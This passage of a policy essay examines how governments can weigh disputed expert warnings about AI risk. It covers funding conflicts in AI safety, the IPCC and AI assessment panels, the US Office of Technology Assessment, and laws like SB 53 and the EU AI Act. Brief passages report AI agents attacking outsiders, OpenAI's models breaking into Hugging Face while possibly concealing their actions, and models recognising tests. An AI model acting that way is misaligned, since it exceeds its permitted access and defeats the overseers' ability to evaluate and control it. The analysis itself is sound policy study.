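| Regulatory capture | Experts support rules that protect their sponsors | Mixed evidence | Sponsors would save money under lighter rules |
| Shared ideology | Members keep their beliefs when the evidence turns against them | A shared outlook, but no clear refusal to update | A shared outlook among some, but no clear refusal to update |

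Medical researchers have tested whether funding biases findings. In a 2017 review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report favourable results. AI researchers could run a similar test by giving the same model to two teams, one funded by Coefficient and one not, and comparing their reports.

The evidence for selection is stronger. According to the dataset, donors have spent $326 million on field-building, which includes fellowships and training, more than on any other kind of AI safety work. Haas observed that career prospects and funders' leanings influence which questions specialists choose to study. People who already fear AI are also more likely to want careers in AI safety, so the donors need not have changed anyone's mind.

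The evidence on regulatory capture is harder to interpret. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law does little to protect large companies from start-ups, though it may suit the richest developers better than mid-sized ones. The sceptics' sponsors have a more direct interest, since avoiding a rule saves a company the cost of complying with it.

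Haas expected members of an epistemic community to share values, so the fact that AI safety experts do is not much of an objection to calling them one. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* criticises the field's culture but traces its central fear to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before any AI company existed to pay him, that machines might come to dominate people. The more serious worry is that those who believe in the danger would not notice if they were wrong. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants barely changed their estimates, but the sceptics barely changed theirs either.

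Industry groups have used these charges to attack AI safety. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of that autumn's criticism of AI safety, though he concedes that many groups on the other side are well funded too. Johnston runs a campaign group, the Midas Project, so his motives deserve the same scrutiny.

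### Do the replies succeed?

Ministers usually cannot check experts' arguments the way other researchers can, so they have to consider whether the experts had a reason to mislead. Who funded the work therefore matters to ministers, even though an argument may be sound regardless of its funding.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence that the warnings are sincere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

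Alexander concludes that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false", and his evidence against a plot to invent the danger is convincing. But it does not rule out selection, in which investors and donors helped people who already held these beliefs become prominent. Similarly, Yann LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years before he founded his own AI company, so the company cannot have caused his scepticism, but it now gives him a financial reason to keep it.

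Government research offers a stronger check on donor influence. AISI is taxpayer-funded, and its own staff discovered the agents' attack on outsiders in July 2026. That is good evidence that donors did not pay researchers to find such behaviour. Government research is a weaker check on shared outlook, because government institutes recruit from the same field. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, for example, had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

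### DuPont's scientists

Haas took his example of corporate scientists who stood by their findings against their company's interest from the ozone case, and events at DuPont partly support him. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, on which the DuPont scientist Mack McFarland had served, published its conclusions. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

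However, Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, also suspect that DuPont wanted regulation to create a market for its substitutes, and add that CFCs were becoming less profitable. The scientists may have opposed the company's immediate interests, as Haas said, but not its longer-term ones. The case therefore shows that company scientists can be honest about a danger, but not that a company will listen when it has nothing to gain.

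DuPont's scientists also had the help of outside checks, which AI researchers often lack. NASA and universities could measure ozone themselves and would have exposed a false report. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning about it. They say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

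Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' further charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. A defender of Anthropic could answer that a unilateral pause would leave frontier AI development to less careful rivals.

The signers include Nate Soares, whose institute wants a ban on more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". People who disagree about AI risk can sign the statement because it attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic. They can think the company is hypocritical without believing the warning. The statement is therefore evidence of widespread distrust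 of Anthropic, but it provides little evidence of agreement about AI risk.

It also counts against Bass's claim that the field cannot afford to harm Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, yet it attacked the company when bad publicity could cost shareholders most. The attack exposed a split within the field between people who think a careful company should build powerful AI and people who think no company should.

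Some signers have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and Hendrycks has advised xAI for a token salary. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers "a rare coalition of prominent figures". The list of signers gives their jobs but doesn't disclose their shareholdings.

### Disclosure and other remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the field has sometimes done it well. When Open Philanthropy published its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and Daniela's brother Dario, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required authors to declare their funding since 2020, but a researcher who publishes on a forum does not have to declare anything.

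Other fields have stricter disclosure rules. Since 2013, American drug and device makers have had to report their payments to doctors for a public database, which makes payments harder to omit than if only the doctors reported them. The IPCC's policy, adopted in 2011, allows authors to hold strong opinions but requires them to disclose financial interests. Under a similar policy for AI, a convinced pessimist could join an expert panel but would have to declare any Anthropic shares.

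Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough.

Removing the financial interest is more reliable. Coefficient Giving has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Safety groups will not gain from that equity when AI companies prosper, though the promise does not cover the donors' own holdings.

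Opposing interests can also fund research jointly. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets its core funding in roughly equal shares from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. When industry groups disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute commissioned an independent team to re-analyse the original data. In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings. A similar institute for AI could take money from developers, governments and philanthropists while choosing its own researchers. Those researchers would need a guaranteed right to examine the models, just as the re-analysis team had access to Harvard's data.

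## Can a scientific assessment speak for a divided field?

A research institute can re-analyse one disputed study, but a minister usually needs to know what hundreds of studies show together. For a scientific assessment, a group of experts reviews the research and tells policymakers what they know, how firmly they know it, and where they disagree. The 1986 ozone assessment brought together experts who already agreed on the basic chemistry, but AI researchers agree on much less. An assessment of their field has to either leave out the most disputed questions or report the disagreement in a way that is useful.

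### How the IPCC agrees on a text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has the best-known procedure. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how governments and organisations nominate experts and a bureau then picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. Authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

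The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. It also grades its confidence in each finding, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Readers often misunderstand these terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent, and that printing the number beside the words helped. Misreading "low confidence" may be more dangerous in a divided field, because a hurried official can take it to mean "improbable" when it means that the experts do not know.

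Delegates from 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. In Madrid in November 1995, the scientists wanted to write that the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, but Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates objected. Oreskes and Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* that participants tried 28 words before the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The scientists got a weaker adjective than they wanted, but oil exporters had accepted that people were probably already changing the climate.

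Once governments have approved a summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in the climate negotiations, so negotiators do not have to argue about the science again. Governments can still resist endorsing the report, however. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

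Approval also slows an assessment and sometimes removes content from it. A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which also notes accusations that political compromise has made the panel's predictions too optimistic. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates approving the summary on reducing emissions cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, where few ministers would look for them. These governments were protecting themselves from blame, not disputing the size of the danger. Scientists can also understate a danger without pressure from governments.

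### The pressure to speak with one voice

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists felt a need to present a united view. Many feared that politicians would mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to wait. Scientists also expected to lose more credibility by overstating a threat than by understating it.

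Suppose the health ministry asks its 100 toxicologists for a statement about the sealant that all of them can accept. Seventy put the probability of harm at 0.1 per cent and thirty at 20 per cent, so they might agree on "at least 0.1 per cent". This is consistent with both estimates, but an official who treats it as the panel's estimate will think the risk is a tenth of the 1 per cent action threshold, although the average of the toxicologists' estimates is 6.07 per cent.

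Something similar happened with sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Satellites then showed glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster, which the models could not reproduce. IPCC scientists could not agree on how much this would add, so the 2007 report left any further acceleration out of its range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The IPCC explained the omission, and the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but the highest number in the summary had fallen just as the evidence became more worrying. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres for very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

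Assessments can also exaggerate. The 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After this mistake was discovered, an independent review in 2010 criticised some authors for expressing high confidence in claims with little evidence. All three dangers in *Discerning Experts* turned out to be real, so the book was more likely to find understatement than false alarms. The book's evidence is convincing for one kind of case, in which experts agree on the lower estimates of a harm but dispute the higher ones. AI may be such a case, since Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

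### Three assessments of AI

In February Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on the drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. The nominating countries include China but not the United States.

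The contributors are divided. Sayash Kapoor, who expects institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, was in the writing group, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, was a senior adviser. On some questions they list several possibilities. For example, AI progress before 2030 might slow down, continue at its recent pace, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI speeds up AI research. The executive summary calls all three plausible without ranking them. This is fair to all the contributors, but a minister cannot use it to judge whether a threshold for action has been met.

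The report's first version, an interim one published in 2024, also included a dissent. The UK government had promised that the report would highlight areas of consensus and dissent, and Pouget and colleagues describe a short note in which Ireland's representative called the report's tone "excessively negative". Readers could therefore see what the objection was.

The United Nations has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. They serve as individuals, and their mandate excludes military AI. The panel (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse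 every point.

Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Like the 2023 statement on extinction, this claim is broad enough for people with very different estimates of the risk to accept. The preliminary report gives no probability of catastrophe.

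Wording that a panel agrees on can also hide who is responsible. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but leaves out the people who build them. He is right about the definition but too harsh on the rest of the panel's report, which discusses at length how a few companies decide what to release and which risks to accept.

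The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in September, only two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The panel gives two explanations. The default one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel also concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". This is a strong conclusion to draw largely from one incident that poor security might explain, even with the wider research it cites. Government delegates would probably have cut the phrase, but they would also have taken much longer to publish.

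The Singapore Consensus has a narrower aim. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced it after a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They agreed on research priorities, such as tests that still work when a model detects them and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation denounced Anthropic six months later.

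People can agree on research priorities without agreeing on the danger. But those priorities range from removing child abuse images from training data to preventing loss of control over AI, and a funder with a limited budget would have to choose among them.

| Assessment | Role of governments | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate authors, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Five to seven years |
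| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Yearly |
| UN panel on AI | Appointed the members through the General Assembly, but do not approve findings | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore organises the meeting; some officials contribute | Meetings in 2025 and 2026 |

All three AI groups agree that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often "distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment", so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. It remains uncertain how likely people are to lose control of AI. The UN panel's brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

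The agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. The three groups also share much of their evidence. The finding about tests is still credible because it rests on published experiments that other researchers can repeat.

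### Two reports, or a conference?

In a paper that came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Each report could draw on the other, but a delay at the UN would not delay the scientists' report.

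Governments adopted only part of this design. They gave the UN panel a yearly schedule and kept themselves out of its drafting. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role, and richer countries opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. There are now two yearly reports by independent scientists and none that governments have approved. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the discussion of AI risks without winning governments' support. The preliminary report covers topics as varied as crop forecasts and chatbots for lonely people, but the panel focused its September brief on one danger.

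Even if the panel is independent of governments, companies could still influence it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The founding resolution also did not define the panel's rules of procedure, whereas all the IPCC's member governments decide on its rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Bommasani thought that existing bodies summarised evidence but did nothing to form a consensus, and that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference attended by more than 16,000 people in 2024, should take on the job. He suggested a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after the conference. This work could start with technical questions that laws already depend on. For example, the European Union requires developers to use state-of-the-art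 evaluations, but researchers have not agreed which evaluations qualify. They also dispute whether the computing power used to train a model is a good enough guide to its risk.

Bommasani anticipated the objections that NeurIPS should stay out of policy and that its members disagree too much. He replied that climate scientists had also disagreed fiercely, and that people can often agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. His reply is persuasive for evaluations, which researchers can compare directly, but less so for catastrophic risk, since eight weeks of discussion in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed either side's views. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry money, as he acknowledges, and machine learning experts are not necessarily experts in bioweapons or institutions. The surveys he proposes are still worth trying, because they could show how many researchers hold each view,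 which an open letter cannot.

### One voice or a range of views?

An agreed statement is harder for politicians to exploit than conflicting estimates. If an assessment gives estimates of 0.1 and 20 per cent, a minister who wants to do nothing will quote the first and a campaigner will quote the second. The IPCC avoided this by issuing a single statement on the cause of warming, which helped to make the American endangerment finding hard to attack on scientific grounds. But scientists did agree on the cause of warming. If assessors present a divided field as united, any dissenting expert can expose them, and readers may then doubt even the findings that everyone accepts.

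The speed of AI progress strengthens the case for publishing the range of expert views. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows between three- and eightfold in a year, and at least 380-fold in five years, the shortest IPCC cycle. Experts who spend years negotiating a sentence about what AI can do will publish it too late. An American programme on acid rain, which spent ten years and about half a billion dollars on research, also published its final assessment too late, after Congress had passed the law it was meant to inform.

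The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next full report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*. The panel could keep its agreed findings on mechanisms and tests, which should change fairly slowly, and add each member's own dated estimate of the main risks, with reasons. The secretariat could collect these estimates privately before discussion and again afterwards, so that members don't adjust their numbers to suit their colleagues. Ministers could then see whether a new incident had changed the sceptics' estimates or only raised those of members who were already worried.

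## Can a legislature judge technical warnings for itself?

A minister can ask her department's scientists to explain a scientific assessment. Most legislators have only a few assistants, who also answer voters' letters. For technical advice, legislators depend on government agencies, lobbyists and expert witnesses, many of whom have a stake in the vote. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees got their advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

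The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbyists have been circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A lawmaker who adopts this wording is choosing a threshold for government action, perhaps without noticing. As long as experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, the government could hardly prove that such an escape was imminent.

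A legislator who did not understand the chemistry of ozone could still rely on the chemists, because they agreed. When experts disagree, she has to decide whom to believe, and the people who choose the witnesses may already have taken sides. If a parliament held a hearing on a sealant used in water mains, each party would invite toxicologists who supported its position. Members would already know that toxicologists disagreed, and they might not learn from the hearing that all the sceptics were relying on a single study. A scientist working for the committee could find that out in a few weeks.

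### The Office of Technology Assessment

In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the benefits and harms of new technology. The governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party in each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. With six votes each, neither party could issue a subpoena alone if everyone voted.

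The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. So could the board, or the director in consultation with the board. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how a small team then recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times, and as many as 100 outsiders might comment on the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, and the director and then the board approved the report. A typical study took one to two years, cost about $500,000 and ran to 200 or 300 pages.

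The OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress limited it to 143 employees for its last decade, so it relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 publications in all, including background papers and workshop proceedings.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared policies in its reports without recommending one. It also learned to wait for requests from Congress. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own, annoyed the board and lasted barely a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests.

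### The dispute over missile defence

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, revived the argument over missile defence that had preceded the 1972 treaty. The OTA commissioned a background paper from the physicist Ashton Carter. Two senators, one from each party, then asked the office to publish it in time for a hearing in April 1984.

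Carter drew on full access to classified studies for *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it, and thought informed specialists agreed. He was more cautious about a partial defence, such as one that protected missile silos. Whether a partial defence was wise depended on its purpose, whether the technology could achieve that purpose, and side effects such as a matching Soviet defence.

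The Defense Department asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors. Gibbons consulted three outside experts, who advised him to keep it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, that Carter had worked with a group opposed to the SDI, and that the paper revealed sensitive information without a formal security clearance. The board had not approved the paper. Background papers did not need its approval, and this one cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 the director could spend on his own authority. Commentators nevertheless cited it as the office's official verdict.

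Carter's associations do not show that his physics was wrong, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in defending its own programme. But Warner was right that such a contentious paper needed more review. He proposed letting advisory panels veto reports they considered biased or inaccurate, which would have made it easy to suppress an unwelcome finding. His other suggestion, to print panel members' dissents, was better.

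The Office of Technology Assessment's full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), had a panel of 21. The panel included two prominent sceptics, Carter and Richard Garwin, but also executives from three aerospace companies and Frederick Seitz, who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. Warner had counted about four opponents of the SDI for every sympathiser. The staff said they wanted to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate.

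The staff began with what the two sides shared. Both wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, and both supported some research on missile defence. The two sides disagreed about how likely the technology was to become worth deploying, and about whether research should be urgent. The staff then described five research programmes that Congress could fund, and the assumptions behind each.

| Research programme | What a supporter would have to believe |
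|---|---|
| The SDI: develop advanced technology quickly and decide in the 1990s whether to build it | Advanced defences are promising enough to justify the hurry |
| Deploy existing technology soon | Even a modest defence is valuable |
| Prepare defences for the early to mid-1990s | Better technology is worth a short wait, but not a long one |
| Study advanced technology slowly, with less money | It may work eventually, but nobody will know within a few years |
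| Combine slower research with plans for a basic defence | The country mainly needs to be ready in case the Soviet Union abandons the 1972 treaty |

The OTA still reached firm conclusions. It found that protecting the whole American population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to stop it, and added that the administration seemed to agree. Existing technology, it found, could make an attack on missile silos much more costly, but nobody could yet tell how effective an affordable system would be. A senator could therefore see which parts of the dispute the evidence had largely settled, and which depended on future research or on how much risk he was willing to accept.

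This format did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from attack. The OTA's *SDI* (1988) examined the technology in more detail and warned of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically in its first wartime use. That year Senator Jesse Helms called the OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later replied that the office had simply reported its finding that the system would not work as claimed.

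It is hard to tell how much difference the studies made. Congress gave the SDI less money than Reagan requested, but it had begun to do so before the 1985 report. The shield had not been built when President Clinton's administration ended the programme in 1993. The office's influence is easier to see on the narrower question of lie detectors. In 1983 it reported that research had not established their validity for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose.

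### Why did Congress close it?

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that removed the OTA's funding, admitted that the office had done a good job but argued that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, could do the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving the office into the CRS with a smaller budget, but the Senate's appropriations committee thought this would harm the CRS. The OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

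Packard's charge of duplication was weak. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* explained that the GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes and the CRS supplied quick information, while the OTA did deeper technical analysis. Congress later spent years building a similar capacity at the GAO, which it would not have needed to do if the GAO had already had one.

The complaint about speed had more substance. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Supporters answered that the staff also briefed members, testified and wrote memos before a report was ready. A late report could still be useful if the decision came up again, as SDI funding did every year, but it was useless to a committee that would vote only once.

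The accusation of partisanship is harder to assess. The board was evenly divided, but committee chairs requested most of the work, and Democrats chaired every House committee until 1995. That could have skewed the choice of subjects even if each report was fair. But missile defence is a poor example of this, because Republicans controlled the Senate at the time and its Foreign Relations Committee was one of the two committees that requested the full assessment.

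### Did the closure weaken Congress?

Congress has lost capacity. In a 2019 study that Congress commissioned, the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites cuts since 1985 of 29 per cent at the CRS and 41 per cent at the GAO. But this general decline began before the OTA closed, so the figures cannot show the effect of its closure.

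The supply of technology assessments after the OTA closed is better evidence. Congress briefly made more requests to the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level. The GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, about as many full reports as the OTA had completed in a single year. Congress therefore lost most of its supply. Nobody has shown that it passed worse laws as a result, which would require comparing similar bills with and without the office's help.

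### What replaced it

In January 2019 the GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It began with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140. The team works for an audit agency and has no governing board of legislators. Besides assessing technology, it evaluates federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating costs.

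Legislatures elsewhere have arranged things differently.

| Office | Who oversees it | Who does the work | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–1995 | Twelve members of Congress, split evenly by party | Its own staff and many contractors | Long reports with policy options |
| GAO team, since 2019 | The head of the GAO | GAO staff, with outside experts | Technology assessments and audits |
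| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | A small staff and visiting doctoral students | Briefings of about four pages |
| German Office of Technology Assessment, since 1990 | The parliament's research committee | Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under contract | Long reports |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel, since 1987 | Members of the European Parliament | Mostly outside researchers | Studies with policy options |

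The British office gives members briefings they can read before a debate, but four pages leave little room for new analysis. In the German arrangement, a committee of members chooses the subjects and researchers outside parliament study them. It can also work quickly. Its report on ChatGPT appeared in April 2023, five months after the program's release.

American attempts to bring back the OTA have mostly come from Democrats. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. According to LegiScan, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and its 2023 successor had 11 Democrats and no Republicans. The 2019 bill died in committee. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so in 2025 the office still existed in law but had no money, staff or board.

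On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. One of the sponsors, Sean Casten, says in Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that he can evaluate energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill provides no money and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. The most recent funding request was for $6 million a year, less than a fifth of the OTA's final budget adjusted for inflation.

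### What could such an office add on AI?

Much of the evidence lawmakers need about AI belongs to the companies that develop it. In April 2025 the GAO's team reported that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the risks of generative AI, partly because developers do not disclose some key technical information. A revived board could use its subpoena power to demand a company's test results. But the 1972 act also forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities, so the office would need a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute to check those results. It should also agree on rules for handling trade secrets before it publishes anything, to avoid repeating the dispute over Carter's paper.

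An 18-month study would be too slow for many questions about AI. At the recent rate of progress, AI systems would be completing software tasks about six times as long as they could at its start, or longer, by the time it appeared. Two weeks is enough to explain existing research to a member, but not to investigate a disputed claim. Quick answers are also risky, as the OTA found when the paper that skipped the full review caused it more trouble than any other. The office could reduce that risk by basing its short answers on a thoroughly reviewed assessment that it keeps up to date.

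The office would probably help most by producing a table like the one on missile defence, with AI bills in place of research programmes. International assessments already describe the disagreement among experts, but they do not show an American committee how it bears on a particular clause. For the draft bill that requires an "imminent" risk, the office could say which dangers the bill would let the government act on in time. It could also identify measures that would be worth taking even on the sceptics' estimates. Scientists borrowed from industry would know the technology well, but they should not assess bills that affect their employers.

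Members would still have to use the advice. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists hopes that they will bring their questions early and keep coming back if the office does its job well. Even members who understand their options may reject the expensive ones. In 1991 the OTA described measures that could cut American carbon dioxide emissions to between 20 and 35 per cent below their 1987 level by 2015. Congress passed some of the cheaper ones the following year, including efficiency standards for electric motors, but emissions in 2015 were higher than in 1987.

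## Have governments acted on AI risk before experts agreed?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk while experts still disagree about how likely it is. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. Most of these measures call for developers to share information, some call for tests or audits, and very few restrict what a company may build.

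| Measure | Disclosure | Testing and audits | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk; no compulsory audit | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Similar | None in the final version |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Document the model; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model, partly by trying to defeat its safeguards | The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
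| White House accord (2026) | Announce a roadmap for safety controls | Hire an external auditor | None |

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The legislators cited a report by a state-appointed expert group and wrote that there was "concern" that advanced AI could pose such risks. They did not claim that experts agreed or say how likely such an incident was. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding.

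New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Those changes removed the ban on risky releases. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

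The European Union's AI Act goes further by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer who disagrees has to argue the case. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, so it comes close to the strong reading of precaution. The act's preamble cites international work that had identified misuse and loss of control as risks needing attention, but does not estimate how likely they are. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union.

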